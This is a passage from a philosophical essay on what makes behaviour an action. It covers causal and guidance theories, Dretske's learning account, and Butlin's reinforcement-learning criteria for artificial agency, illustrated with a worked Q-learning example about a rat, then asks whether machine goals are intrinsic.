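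Löhrer thinks the failure is more fundamental, because "in the right way" is a normative phrase, whereas causal relations either hold or don't. But sorting causal routes into right and wrong ones is not mysterious. A cold room can make a thermostat switch on the heating by bending its metal strip, or by cracking a wire and causing a short circuit. An engineer will call only the first route the right one. Löhrer could answer that the engineer is relying on what the thermostat is *for*, and causal theorists would then have to explain what desires and intentions are for.

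### Knowing what you are doing

Anscombe thought the difference lay in how agents know what they are doing. The climber finds out that his hand is opening much as a bystander would, while someone who lets go on purpose doesn't need to find out. Similarly, I have to look at the board to know what you are writing on it, but I can know what I am writing without looking. Anscombe called this *practical knowledge* and held that people have it without observation.

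People also know without observation where their limbs are, so practical knowledge must involve something more. Anscombe's example was a man moving his arms up and down. When asked why, he says he is operating a pump. When asked why he is doing that, he says he is pumping water to a house, and when asked why again, he says he is poisoning the people who live there with the water. His answers go from means to end, and his action is intentional under the descriptions he would give. If he said "I was not aware I was doing that" when asked why he was pumping water, he would not be pumping it intentionally.

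Anscombe borrowed from Thomas Aquinas the idea that practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands". On the usual reading, this means at least that the agent's understanding makes the movement the action it is and sets the standard for it. If I write "cot", a bystander who thought I was writing "cat" is mistaken about what happened, but if I meant to write "cat", the mistake is in my writing. Kietzmann (2022) argues in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge* that Anscombe and Georg Henrik von Wright can distinguish the reason an agent acts on from the reasons the agent merely has, without treating reasons as causes.

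Davidson objected that people can do things intentionally without knowing that they are doing them. In his example, someone writes heavily on a page, hoping to make ten legible carbon copies, but isn't confident that the pressure is reaching the bottom sheet. If all ten copies come out, Davidson says, the person made them intentionally. Anscombe's defenders reply that we should consider the action while it is in progress. A writer who can check the copies and go over the page again knows "I am making ten copies" even if the first attempt produces only five, just as I can know that I am crossing a street before I reach the other side. If the writer has only one chance, making ten good copies may depend too much on luck to count as intentional.

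The reply is less convincing when luck plays no part in how the agent acts. John Schwenkler describes a man who is filling a cistern and knows that several nearby cisterns are broken, but not which ones. His happens to be sound. He is filling it on purpose and is in full control of the pump, yet the most he can say is that he *thinks* he is filling it. Davidson required only that an agent know what they are doing under at least one description under which it is intentional. The man meets this weaker requirement because he knows that he is pumping.

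People can also be wrong about why they are acting. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed many experiments in which participants gave reasons for their behaviour that could not have been the real ones. They concluded that people interpret their own behaviour instead of directly perceiving what moved them, though these interpretations may often be right. Critics have found serious problems with the methods. Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion is awkward for anyone who thinks that agents simply know their reasons. Davidson can accept it more easily, because he holds that reasons are causes, and people can be mistaken about causes.

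### Timing an intention

The causal theory depends on the empirical claim that states such as intentions cause people to move. In the 1980s, the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet ran an experiment that many people took to show that conscious intentions do not cause movement. He asked participants to make a simple, prearranged movement whenever they felt the urge, and to use a clock to report when they felt it. Meanwhile, electrodes on the scalp recorded the *readiness potential*, a change in the brain's electrical activity known to precede intentional movements. It began about 350 milliseconds before the reported urge. Libet concluded that people do not consciously initiate their movements, and that they lack free will in the ordinary sense.

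Even if the timings are accurate, the urge may have helped cause the movement, since it came after the readiness potential but before the movement. The urge could still be a cause even if something else caused it. The participants had also intended to move since they agreed to the instructions, long before any readiness potential began. And Davidson never required the relevant mental states to be conscious at the time. A cook may add spice to improve a stew without thinking about it, provided the cook would have reasoned that way if the matter had come to mind.

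The psychologist Daniel Wegner went further than Libet and argued that conscious intentions preview actions but never cause them. His evidence was that people can feel that they are doing something when they are not, and can act without feeling that they are. But this shows only that the feeling is fallible, which it could be even if intentions usually cause movements.

In 2012, Aaron Schurger and colleagues gave a different account of the readiness potential. Brain activity always fluctuates at random. In their model, if a person has no reason to move at one moment rather than another, the movement happens when a fluctuation crosses a threshold. To measure the readiness potential, researchers line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average them. Since each movement follows a fluctuation that happened to be rising, the average shows a steady build-up, even if the brain had not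 decided anything when it began. They tested the model successfully.

On this account, chance settles the timing only because Libet's task gave the participants no reason to choose one moment over another. Larry, by contrast, has a reason to go to the barber, and if Gus closes at five, Larry also has a reason to go before then.

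## Guiding a movement while it happens

A desire for a haircut may get Larry out of his front door, but he still has to walk to the barber's. On the way he steps round a puddle, slows down behind a pushchair and hurries when the traffic lights are about to change. Harry Frankfurt thought that this control over the walk as it happens is what makes it an action.

In *The problem of action* (1988, first published in 1978), Frankfurt accepts that actions have causes, as other events do, but denies that an action must have any particular kind of causal history. If all that matters is which mental states came before a movement, a causal theory would count the movement as an action even if those states vanished just as it began. Frankfurt also objects, in a passage quoted in *Frankfurt’s Further Objections to Causal Theories of Action*, that on a causal theory people who know they are acting would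 have to know it from their understanding of how the movement came about, rather than from their awareness of what is happening now.

Causal theorists can reply that a mental state may continue to affect a movement after it has started. Someone swimming the Channel keeps swimming because she still intends to reach the other side, and if she gives up that intention she will climb into the boat. Because she still has the intention, she can know that she is swimming on purpose without thinking back to when she set off. Aguilar (2020), in *The Standard Story of Action and the Problem of Agential Guidance*, quotes Mele's description of intentions as states that start, sustain, guide and monitor what people do. Frankfurt's complaint about timing therefore counts only against theories in which the mental state merely triggers the movement, as it does in the case of the nervous climber. But this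 reply doesn't explain what guiding a movement involves.

### Correcting for a push

Frankfurt began with *purposive* behaviour, which meets two conditions. First, its course is subject to adjustments that compensate for forces that would otherwise interfere with it. Second, whatever explains the interference does not also explain the adjustments, which come from an independent mechanism that is ready to make them. Babcock and McShea describe a dung beetle hurrying away from the dung pile before other beetles can steal its ball. It keeps to its course over stones, through grass and even across an experimenter's hand. A stone may explain why the beetle swerves, but it does not explain why the beetle then returns to its course.

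An autopilot on a model boat does something similar. Suppose that at each step it measures how far the boat is from its line and removes half the error. If a gust pushes the boat 4 units off, the error shrinks to 2, then 1, then 0.5, and after *n* steps it is 4/2ⁿ.

A marble in a bowl also comes back after a push. It usually rolls past the bottom a few times first, but in thick syrup it would creep straight back, and with the right slope its distances from the bottom at equal time intervals could be 2, 1 and 0.5 units, the same numbers as for the boat.

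Frankfurt's second condition seems to separate the marble from the boat. The slope of the bowl brings the marble back, but it also helps explain how far the push sent it, since the same push on a flat surface would have sent it further. The gust alone explains the boat's 4-unit error, and the autopilot explains only the return. If we unplug the autopilot, the gust will still push the boat 4 units off its line, and the boat will stay there.

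This works less neatly for a faster autopilot. If it turns the rudder while the gust is still blowing, it helps explain how far the boat drifts, just as the slope does for the marble. The idea of an independent mechanism is more useful here than the wording about explanation, because the autopilot has parts that register the error and correct it, and we can give the boat a new course by changing a setting. The bowl has no such parts, so we would have to tilt or reshape it to give the marble a new resting place.

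Even if the definition excludes the marble, it includes the autopilot, the thermostat and the pupil of your eye, which widens as the light fades and narrows if someone turns on a lamp. The pupil's behaviour is purposive in Frankfurt's sense, but you are not doing it. Frankfurt therefore added that an action must be guided by the agent, not by some "local process" in the agent's body.

### The coasting driver

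Guidance does not require constant correction. Frankfurt described a driver whose car is coasting downhill under gravity. The driver is happy with its speed and direction and never brakes or steers. Frankfurt held that the car is still under the driver's guidance because the driver is prepared to intervene and is in a position to do so. Similarly, the mechanism that guides a bodily movement may never have to correct it. Di Nucci thinks this is an advantage, because if controlling a movement were always a further thing the agent did, we would have explained action in terms of another action.

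Mele responded in 1997 with two variations, which Carter (2023) sets out in *The Coast is Not Clear*. In one, if the driver tried to intervene, a mind-reading demon would paralyse him. He never tries, so the demon does nothing. Mele says the driver's coasting is still an action, even though he is in no position to brake. In the other, a reckless driver has decided to coast no matter what, and so isn't prepared to brake.

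Frankfurt can't easily dismiss the demon, because he made this kind of example famous. In 1969 he argued that people can be responsible for what they do even if someone was waiting to make sure they did it. Di Nucci concludes that this argument and the guidance account are incompatible. Carter would keep the guidance account and give up the 1969 argument. Carter also points out that the reckless driver can still brake, and would probably do so if he saw his family in the road.

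The demon's victim may be like a driver whose brakes and steering have failed without his noticing. That driver is coasting willingly, but he has no more control over the car than his passengers do. If willing coasting is enough for action, Mele is right and Frankfurt's requirement is too strict. But someone who thinks action requires control could reply that neither driver is actually driving, though both believe they are.

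Breathing raises the opposite problem, that being able to intervene may not be enough. *Agentially Controlled Action* points out that you can hold or deepen your breath almost whenever you like, yet ordinary breathing is not something you do. Sensors in the brainstem and near the heart detect changes in your blood gases, and a centre in the brainstem adjusts your breathing rhythm. When you take a deep breath before a speech, the motor cortex also sends commands to the muscles. You can intervene in both cases, but only the deep breath is an action. The paper concludes that agents control a movement only when they actually intervene in it, though they may do so through constant small corrections.

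On a fair reading of his view, Frankfurt can reply to the breathing case that a movement is yours only if you are the one guiding it, and that being able to override it isn't enough. A mechanism in the brainstem guides ordinary breathing, so his view gives the right answer about breathing if the brainstem's guidance isn't yours. But the brainstem and the motor cortex are both parts of you, so we need a reason to count the motor cortex's guidance as yours and not the brainstem's.

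### What spiders have in common with people

Frankfurt thought that any answer should also apply to a walking spider. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the spider's control of its legs as a low-level kind of active doing. If a boy tied strings to the spider's legs and pulled them to make the legs move in the same pattern, the spider would not be walking.

According to *Frankfurt’s Argument from Spiders*, Frankfurt concluded that the contrast between the two spiders is the same as the contrast between a person's actions and the things that merely happen to that person. Spiders don't have intentions or deliberate, so intentions can't explain the contrast in spiders or, if it is the same contrast, in people.

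Buckareff suggests that something in a spider may function as an intention, which challenges the claim about spiders. The claim that the contrast is the same for spiders and people is also open to doubt. A clockwork watch and a digital watch can both be running or stopped, but the difference depends on a spring in one and a battery in the other. Similarly, intentions might do for people what something simpler does for spiders. Frankfurt could answer that there is still a general account of what it is for a watch to run, and that he was looking for the equivalent account of action. That seems right, but it leaves room for a causal theory of how people in particular guide their movements.

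### When the guidance is the agent's own

In his 2009 paper "Primitive Agency and Natural Norms", Tyler Burge gave an answer meant to cover very simple creatures. Pollon (2019) examines it in detail in *Agency in the Natural World*. For Burge, action is "functioning, coordinated behavior by the whole organism" that comes from its central capacities and not purely from its subsystems. A paramecium, which is a single cell, acts when it turns its whole body so that its mouth faces some food. Proteins passing through its membrane do not count as behaviour, because only part of the cell is involved. Shivering is useful behaviour by the whole animal, but Burge calls it passive because it does not come from central capacities.

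Pollon objects that Burge never explains what these capacities are. In larger animals, Burge connects them roughly with the central nervous system, but a paramecium has no nervous system. The nucleus is the obvious substitute, but it helps regulate nearly everything a cell does, so nearly all of the cell's behaviour would count as action. If we count only what the nucleus controls directly, swimming may not qualify, because sensors and channels in the cell's outer surface do most of the steering. Larger animals raise the same difficulty, since their brains control shivering as well as action.

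Burge reasonably began with clear examples and did not offer his description as a definition. But Pollon argues that the account is so flexible that no discovery about organisms could count against it. Pollon proposes instead that basic agency consists in moving towards the best overall place to be, given several competing needs. Biologists can test this on creatures such as the water flea *Daphnia*, which moves up and down in the water each day. It is harder to see how the proposal applies to someone knitting in a chair, who has no need to go anywhere.

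Buehler, in *Guidance of Visual Attention*, uses the psychology of primates to look for the agent's guidance. A macaque searching bushes for raspberries directs its attention from one place to the next. But a bright object that suddenly appears at the edge of its view captures its attention, and this shift is passive. Psychologists attribute such shifts to a fast system that responds to physically striking things, often regardless of the animal's goals.

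Buehler argues that the macaque's *central executive system* controls the search but not the capture. This system brings together information from the senses, memory and other capacities. It switches between tasks, keeps relevant memories active, and suppresses distractions and automatic responses. It too is only a part of the macaque, but it coordinates the other parts, which gives us some reason to treat its control as the macaque's own.

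Anarchic hand syndrome supports this idea. The mechanisms that move the hand may guide it skilfully, but patients can't suppress what it does or coordinate it with whatever else they are doing. The idea also explains why the pupil is different, since its adjustments to light don't depend on whether you are looking for berries or for your keys.

Buehler does not claim to have defined agency. Spiders may have nothing like a primate's executive system, so he suggests, more tentatively, that in every agent some central structure unifies the agent's different capacities when it guides an act. This is close to Burge's view and has the same problem with the paramecium. Perhaps a single cell is not an agent, or perhaps its parts can be coordinated without any one of them controlling the rest.

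Kelley's *A Control Theory of Action* starts instead from the agent's aims. It defines action as movement that the mover controls, where control depends on the mover's aim, on what would happen in other circumstances and on what explains the movement. An action in this sense is a success by the standard of the agent's own aims. Acid eating into metal does not succeed at anything, because acid has no aims. An aim need not be an intention, since a desire or a representation in the motor system can also set one. Kelley's theory therefore covers more than intentional action but less than Burge's, which also counts creatures as acting when they merely meet standards set by their biological needs.

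Buehler's work raises a difficulty for this approach. When you reach for an apple, your motor system works out how far each finger should bend and how far your wrist should turn. These are aims of a kind, but they seem to belong to your motor system rather than to you. Kelley therefore needs a way to tell which aims are yours, just as Frankfurt needed a way to tell which guidance was yours.

Kelley has a better account of very fast movements. Kelley counts a frog's catching a fly with its tongue as an action, even though the frog does not guide its tongue from start to finish. The frog still has some control, because it would have aimed further left if the fly had been further left. Aguilar treats such movements as exceptions to the rule that agents stay in touch with their actions throughout. But if they are actions, some control consists in getting a movement right before it starts, and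 what happened before the movement matters more than Frankfurt allowed.

### Habit and skill

People do many things without paying much attention, such as tying their shoelaces or walking down a familiar street. Di Nucci lists habits and skilled activities among the challenges to the view that a matching desire and belief must cause every action. These activities fit Frankfurt's account well, because someone who is brushing their teeth while thinking about work will adjust their grip if the brush slips, and can stop if the phone rings. Helen Steward makes a similar point about dancers, who need not consciously supervise every movement but could begin to at any moment.

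But people can also take control of their breathing, so being able to take control is not enough to make toothbrushing an action. A better reason is that even absent-minded toothbrushing is part of something the person set out to do, such as getting ready for bed. They will probably stop if they remember that they have already brushed their teeth, but they will keep breathing whatever they remember.

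Hubert Dreyfus argued that experts absorbed in a skilled activity don't need to represent a goal at all. A tennis player in a rally senses that something is slightly off and moves to put it right, without having in mind what "right" would be. Dreyfus compared this to a soap bubble, which settles into a sphere even though nothing in the bubble represents a sphere.

The comparison is risky because a soap bubble is much like the marble in the bowl. If the player were just settling into balance in the same way, it would be unclear why returning a serve is something the player does. Dreyfus could reply that the player, unlike the bubble, spent years learning to respond this way. But learning alone does not show that the player has no representations, since the player may have learned them too.

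Causal theorists can answer that experts may represent their goals without being aware of it. In a 1998 experiment, Pierre Fourneret and Marc Jeannerod asked people to draw a straight line to a target. The participants could see the line on a screen but not their hand. When a computer tilted the line slightly, they moved their hand at an angle to compensate, without noticing. This shows that people can be unaware of how they are guiding a movement, so a player's impression of not representing anything is weak evidence that the player has no representations. The experiment doesn't prove that representations guided the corrections.

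The causal theorist can also say that the player intends to return the ball, and that this intention explains the stroke without specifying every detail of it. Mele accepts that simpler representations, of the path a movement should take, may help guide the movement. But if those representations belong only to the motor system, we need to know why the stroke is any more the player's own than the widening of a pupil. A plausible answer is that the representations depend on what the player intends. If the player decides to lob the ball instead of smashing it, the targets for the arm and wrist change, whereas the player's pupils widen in fading light whichever shot the player chooses.

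## Where goals and representations come from

If representations help a tennis player aim a lob, something must make certain of the player's brain states stand for the ball and the court. Dretske's explanation starts from correlations, which exist throughout nature. Lockery and Stich give the example of tree rings. An unusually wide fifth ring *indicates* that the tree grew quickly in its fifth year, because wide rings correlate with fast growth. In a dry region, the same ring also indicates heavy rain that year.

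For Dretske, a representation is an indicator that has the function of indicating something. The ring does not represent the rain because it has no such function. An engineer gave the metal strip in a thermostat this function by connecting it to the heating because it bends as the temperature changes. Anything with a function can fail to perform it. If you hold a lit match near the strip in a cold room, the strip will misrepresent the room as warm.

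The thermostat can't explain how representation first arises, because its function comes from an engineer who already had beliefs and aims. Dretske needed a case in which an indicator gets its function without anyone assigning it, and he found one in animal learning.

### How learning recruits an inner state

Butlin sets out Dretske's theory as three conditions. A system's outputs of a certain type are actions only if:

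1. some type of internal state in the system correlates with a feature of the environment;
2. the system learns to produce those outputs when it is in that state; and
3. it learns this partly because the state correlates with that feature.

A particular output is then an action if the internal state causes it through the connection that learning established.

A bird might peck at various things as it explores. Its visual system enters a certain state whenever a red pellet is in view, which meets the first condition. Red pellets taste good, so the bird learns to peck when it is in that state, which meets the second. This state, rather than some other, came to control the pecking because it occurs when red pellets are in view and red pellets taste good, which meets the third. In Dretske's view, the state now represents a red pellet, and a bird in that state has a simple belief that one is there.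 If the bird pecks at a red bead because the bead puts it in the same state, its belief is false.

The third condition matters because a state can have a meaning that plays no part in what it causes. In Dretske's example, a soprano's high note shatters a glass. Her words mean something, but the glass would have shattered whatever they meant. In the bird, the correlation that gives the state its meaning also helped connect the state to pecking, so what the bird believes helps explain why it pecks. Dretske thought behaviour is action only if thought governs it in this way.

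Lockery and Stich found that this account fits what was known about the nervous systems of animals that learn by conditioning, but they consider it a poor model of human thought. One possible reason is that a person can believe that Jupiter has moons without ever having learned to make a particular movement because of it.

### Could evolution or design do the same work?

Daniel Dennett asked in 1991 why learning has to establish the connection between the world, the inner state and the behaviour, when evolution or a designer could do so. A simple answer is that if evolution or design were enough, thermostats and plants such as the scarlet gilia would be agents. Butlin rightly calls this answer unsatisfying, because it shows what Dretske wants to exclude without explaining why.

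Butlin suggests that learning gives a system some independence from the information that went into making it. A bird that has learned to peck at red pellets can switch to blue ones if the red turn bitter and the blue become tasty. A plant whose flowers change colour at the wrong time can't correct this by trying other times. A defender of Dretske could add that natural selection explains why such plants exist, whereas the bird's own encounters with pellets explain why this bird pecks at them. This gives us some reason to treat the belief it forms from those encounters as its own.

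But under Dretske's learning requirement, a spider's walking is not an action if the spider can walk without having learned to, even though Frankfurt used a walking spider as a clear example of what animals and people have in common. Butlin accepts the requirement for the sake of argument and says that it needs a fuller defence. The spider example is a good reason to doubt that every kind of action depends on learning.

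### A classifier with no goals

Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are too permissive. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts images into 1,000 categories. In training, it assigned each image a probability for every category. The training procedure then compared these probabilities with the correct label and adjusted the strengths of the network's connections to make the right answer slightly more likely next time. In the trained network, a certain pattern of activity correlates with pictures of pandas and causes the output "panda". Training preserved this causal link because the pattern correlates with pandas, so AlexNet meets all three conditions.

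Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because nothing can be both artificial and a product of learning. His argument would exclude AlexNet, which is hard to accept because AlexNet's way of recognising pandas came from training rather than from rules its designers wrote.

Butlin thinks it is unnatural to call AlexNet an agent. It performs a function, classifying images, without pursuing a goal, much as a heart pumps blood. That intuition alone might not persuade someone who counts labelling a panda as a very simple action, but Butlin also points out that AlexNet can't learn to do one thing now in order to be in a better position later. Its answer to one image has no effect on which image comes next, and the feedback only specifies the right answer to the image it has just seen.

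*Reinforcement learning* is different in both respects. The system receives a number, called a reward, after each output, and its outputs affect what it encounters next. DQN, a system described in 2015, reached human-level performance on Atari video games. It received the pixels on the screen and used the game score as its reward, but nobody told it which moves were correct. A move might leave the score unchanged and still be necessary for reaching a position from which high scores are possible.

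Butlin therefore adds a requirement to Dretske's. An agent must be capable of *instrumental behaviour*, which means producing outputs because of what they contribute over a whole episode of interaction, for example by making later rewards available. The learning process must be sensitive to these contributions.

### How credit passes back to an unpaid step

The method DQN used, *Q-learning*, shows how a system can learn to take a step that brings no immediate reward. The system keeps an estimate, Q(s,a), of how much reward will follow if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each action it replaces the old estimate with

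Q(s,a) + α[R + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here R is the reward the system has just received, and Q(s′,a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation. The discount factor, γ, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The expression in square brackets is the difference between what the system now has reason to expect and what it expected before. The learning rate, α, determines how much of this difference the system adds to its earlier estimate.

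Suppose a rat learns in this way, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and all its estimates start at 0. It can press a button that delivers 1 pellet and ends the trial, or pull a chain that delivers no pellets but opens a door to another room. Pressing a lever in that room delivers 10 pellets and ends the trial. On each pass, the rat tries both options.

On the first pass, pulling the chain gives no reward and leads to a lever whose value is still 0, so the chain's value stays at 0. Pressing the lever then gives a reward of 10, and the lever's value rises to 0 + 0.5 × (10 − 0) = 5. On the second pass, pulling the chain still gives no reward, but the lever now has a value of 5, so the chain's value rises to 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0) = 2.25.

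| | Button (pays 1) | Chain (pays 0) | Lever (pays 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After pass 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 |
| After pass 2 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| After pass 3 | 0.875 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| Value approached in the long run | 1 | 9 | 10 |

The button's value can never rise above 1, and after two passes the unpaid step's value is higher than that. But the rat needs to explore to get that far, because after the first pass the button has the higher value. A rat that always chose the option with the higher value would keep pressing the button and never find out how good the chain is.

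This rat pulls the chain because of what pulling it has led to. Butlin thinks this is what gives a whole system a goal, rather than giving its parts functions. A connection inside AlexNet has the function of producing "panda" because training preserved it for having that effect. To explain why the rat pulls the chain, we also have to mention what the rat gets later, over a sequence of steps.

Butlin's account excludes some systems that look clever. A robot programmed to take the shortest route through a particular maze would make useful turns, but it would not have learned to make them. Butlin also excludes systems that learn only which of several slot machines pays best, because playing one machine doesn't change the situation the system faces next. This seems a little too strict, since a person who works out which machine to play is surely acting. Butlin can reply that the person's learning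 is sensitive to longer sequences, even if this task doesn't require this sensitivity.

The hardest case for Butlin's view is a copy of an agent. Suppose engineers record what a trained reinforcement learner does in every situation, then use supervised learning, as with AlexNet, to train a second system to give the same outputs. The two systems now behave identically, but Butlin counts only the original as an agent, because the copy's training did not depend on the consequences of its outputs. He also accepts that an exact replica of an adult human that formed by chance in a swamp would not immediately be an agent. Many people will find it hard to believe that a creature able to hold a conversation is not an agent. His view does conveniently allow a system to remain an agent if its engineers stop it from learning after training, because its past learning still explains what it does.

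Q-learning also depends on a reward signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists among the field's dogmas the assumption that all goals and purposes can be well understood as maximising such a signal. Butlin's account of agency doesn't depend on this assumption, because he allows that human activities can also have goals in other ways.

### Habit and goal-directed control

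The rat in the calculation ends up with a high value for pulling the chain but no record of what pulling it leads to. A *habit*, understood as a mechanism, is this kind of control, where a situation prompts an action because that action was rewarded in the past. This is narrower than the everyday sense in which brushing your teeth is a habit. *Goal-directed control* means choosing an action by working out what it leads to and how much that outcome is worth now.

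Computer scientists call the corresponding methods *model-free* and *model-based*. Q-learning is model-free. Butlin describes a model-based method called R-Max, which keeps one table of the situations each action leads to and another of how rewarding each situation is. It looks ahead a fixed number of steps, adds up the expected rewards for each sequence of actions and takes the first action in the best sequence.

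The difference matters when an outcome changes in value. Suppose the rat has practised until its values are almost 1, 9 and 10. Then, away from the lever, it eats the food the lever delivers, falls ill and no longer wants that food, though it still likes the pellets from the button. A rat that searches a model can change its estimate for the food, work out that the chain now leads to nothing it wants, and press the button at once.

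A rat that relies on stored values will keep pulling the chain. Its first fruitless trip lowers the lever's value to 5 but leaves the chain's at 9, because the lever's value was still 10 when the rat pulled the chain. The next four trips lower the chain's value to 6.75, 4.5, 2.81 and 1.69. The sixth lowers it below 1, and the rat switches to the button.

Butlin counts both rats as agents because both are sensitive to what their actions lead to. The rat with the habit passes information about rewards back through a sequence of actions, while the other rat looks forward through the sequence. The rat with the habit therefore has a goal in Butlin's sense, even though its behaviour isn't under goal-directed control.

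Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, goes further and argues that systems which search forward through a model can do something we can reasonably call acting for reasons. A comparison with Larry's trip to the barber makes this plausible. Larry had a desire for a haircut and a belief about where to get one. A model-based system has an estimate of how good an outcome is and a separate estimate of how to reach it, and together they produce the action. The system can revise either estimate without the other, just as Larry could learn that Gus has moved and still want a haircut. A stored value of 9 combines the two estimates, so it could result from a reward of 9 now or a reward of 10 one step later, and the two cases can't be distinguished from the number alone.

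This is acting for reasons in a modest sense. Like Ferrero's dog, the system does not recognise its reasons as reasons, and it can't consider whether they are good ones. Still, the entries in its tables correlate with the world, come from learning, control what the system does and can be wrong. If the bird believes there is a red pellet in front of it, it is hard to deny that such a system has something like beliefs.

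It is less clear why the system must have learned the model. Butlin holds that a system is not an agent if it only plans with a model its programmers supplied. On this view, a chess program that searches thousands of positions is not an agent if its programmers supplied the rules and the scores. But a tourist who plans a route with a borrowed map clearly acts for a reason without having learned the streets by walking them. Butlin could answer that the tourist learned to read maps and to care about arriving on time, while the program learned nothing.

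Others hold that agency requires a model. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines agency as the ability to model what would happen if one acted in various ways, and allows that both natural and artificial systems may have it. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) says that many disciplines treat deliberation with a model as a hallmark of genuine agency. By this standard, the rat that has only stored values is not an agent. Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, are less strict, and compare model-free learners to the fast, automatic side of human thinking, which psychologists call System 1.

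A reasonable compromise is that stored values can be enough for a minimal agent, but acting for reasons requires a model. Someone who turns towards the office on a Saturday out of habit has still acted, even if they would have gone the other way had they thought about where they were going.

### Goals that come from staying alive

The rat's calculation assumes that pellets are worth having. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) proposes that goals originally come from a system's need to keep itself going. A bacterium constantly breaks down and rebuilds itself, and it will fall apart if it runs out of food. Sugar is therefore good for the bacterium whether or not anyone thinks so, and swimming towards sugar is something it needs to do.

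On this account, an agent must meet three conditions. The first is *individuality*, which means that the system must distinguish itself from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a workplace only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If an agent also needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need another observer, and so on. A living cell avoids this regress because its chemical reactions produce one another and the membrane that holds them together.

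The second condition, *interactional asymmetry*, is that the system must be an active source of what passes between it and its environment. Barandiaran and colleagues settled on *modulation* as the criterion, meaning that the system sometimes changes the conditions of its interaction with the world. A gliding bird does this by adjusting its wings, and a person diving off a cliff into the sea does it by jumping. The researchers also considered measuring who supplies the energy, but the bird is acting even though the wind supplies most of it. They considered statistical measures of influence too, but for most of the way down, the diver is physically almost indistinguishable from a person who fell off the same cliff.

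The last condition is *normativity*. The system must regulate its interaction by a standard that comes from the system itself, so that it can succeed or fail. A bacterium, for example, can fail to find sugar, but a planet cannot fail to follow the law of gravity.

Some cases meet only two of the three conditions. Someone with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of their tremors, but the tremors serve no norm. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the kitten is an individual and the warmth satisfies its needs, but the mother does the warming. A bacterium whose metabolism influences how it swims towards food meets all three.

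In the full definition, an agent is a network of processes that depend on and enable one another and that would run down in isolation. It must also change how it interacts with its environment in ways that help keep some of its processes going. A candle flame is not an agent by this definition. Its heat melts the wax that feeds it, so its processes sustain one another to some extent, but it doesn't change how it burns when the wax is running low.

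This account requires neither learning nor representation, so it applies more easily to spiders and bacteria than Dretske's does. It has more trouble with goals that have little to do with survival, such as knitting a sweater one doesn't need or risking one's life for a stranger. Barandiaran and colleagues reply that habits, social roles and patterns of brain activity can also sustain themselves and create their own norms. This may explain why a devoted knitter feels uneasy after a week without knitting. But it makes the account harder to test, since it is difficult to tell which self-sustaining pattern a single act of kindness keeps going.

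The conditions are also hard to apply exactly. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, report Simon McGregor's criticism that the conditions are difficult to express mathematically. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that the modeller often has to choose what counts as modulation. Abel and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, go further and argue that any measurement of a system's agency depends on a frame of reference.

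In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda compares the self-maintenance account with an ecological one, which identifies goals by how a system behaves across different circumstances. For example, a cheetah chasing a gazelle would have turned left if the gazelle had jumped left, however the cheetah's body works. Löhrer used much the same test to find out why Mary ate her asparagus. Fulda thinks the ecological account captures what explanations by goals are useful for, but doesn't explain what in the physical world makes them true. He recommends using it to identify agents and then using the self-maintenance account to explain what they are made of.

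### Are a machine's goals only borrowed?

A guided missile follows a dodging aircraft much as a cheetah follows a gazelle. Fulda treats them differently because the missile's goal is derivative, set by its designers, while the cheetah's is intrinsic. Barandiaran and colleagues similarly refuse to treat a system as a model of agency if it only meets standards imposed from outside, such as by optimising a function someone else has fixed. DQN appears to be such a system, since its designers chose the game score as its reward.

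If the objection is that something else gave the machine its goal, it also applies to rats and people. Rats did not choose to like sweet food, and people acquire many of their goals from parents and teachers. Evolution, unlike an engineer, has no aims to pass on to a rat. But if we discovered that an engineer had designed the first rats, we would not conclude that rats have never looked for food. The self-maintenance account does not exclude a system just because it was designed, either. A bacterium built from scratch in a laboratory would meet all three conditions if it fed and repaired itself.

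A better objection is that nothing is at stake for the machine. A rat that finds no food will die, whereas losing a game does DQN no harm. Giving a machine the goal of survival doesn't easily fix this. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery is low, but its programmers chose that rule just as they chose the rule about cleaning the floor. Its parts also last when it is switched off, whereas a bacterium's parts decay unless it keeps rebuilding them. *OpenLife* (2026), an artificial-life project that uses agents built from language models, defines lifelike autonomy as acting in ways that contribute to one's own continued existence. To meet the stricter conditions, such agents would have to sustain the processes they consist of, and not merely run on computers that people maintain.

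According to *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), some philosophers tie autonomy to a living metabolism, while others would accept an artificial kind of self-maintenance. Barandiaran and colleagues' account counts against DQN being an agent, but it doesn't rule out every machine, because they say explicitly that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead reads them as requiring metabolism, and concludes that on their view artificial systems lack even minimal agency.

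Acting also probably doesn't require having something at stake. A courier delivers parcels to addresses that other people chose, and still walks to each door on purpose. She does have a further aim, such as earning a living, which gives her a reason to take on the goal, while DQN has no aim behind its score. This difference may matter a great deal to whether anything can be good or bad for DQN. But DQN moves the joystick to the left because such moves have led to higher scores, and this explanation is true whoever chose the score.

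*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which is also concerned with self-maintenance, grants that reinforcement learning captures an important part of normativity, because the system evaluates what it does as part of its continuing interaction with the world. DQN's designers chose what it would pursue but did not tell it how to do so. The value it gives to a move that brings no immediate reward comes from its own history of play, just as the value of the chain comes from the rat's visits to the next room.

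*Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises a different objection, that reinforcement learners can't reassess and replace their objectives. People sometimes can, and this ability may be essential to human autonomy. But a rat can't decide to stop valuing food either, and nobody concludes from this that a rat pressing a lever for food isn't pursuing its own goal.

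## Agency as the best explanation of behaviour

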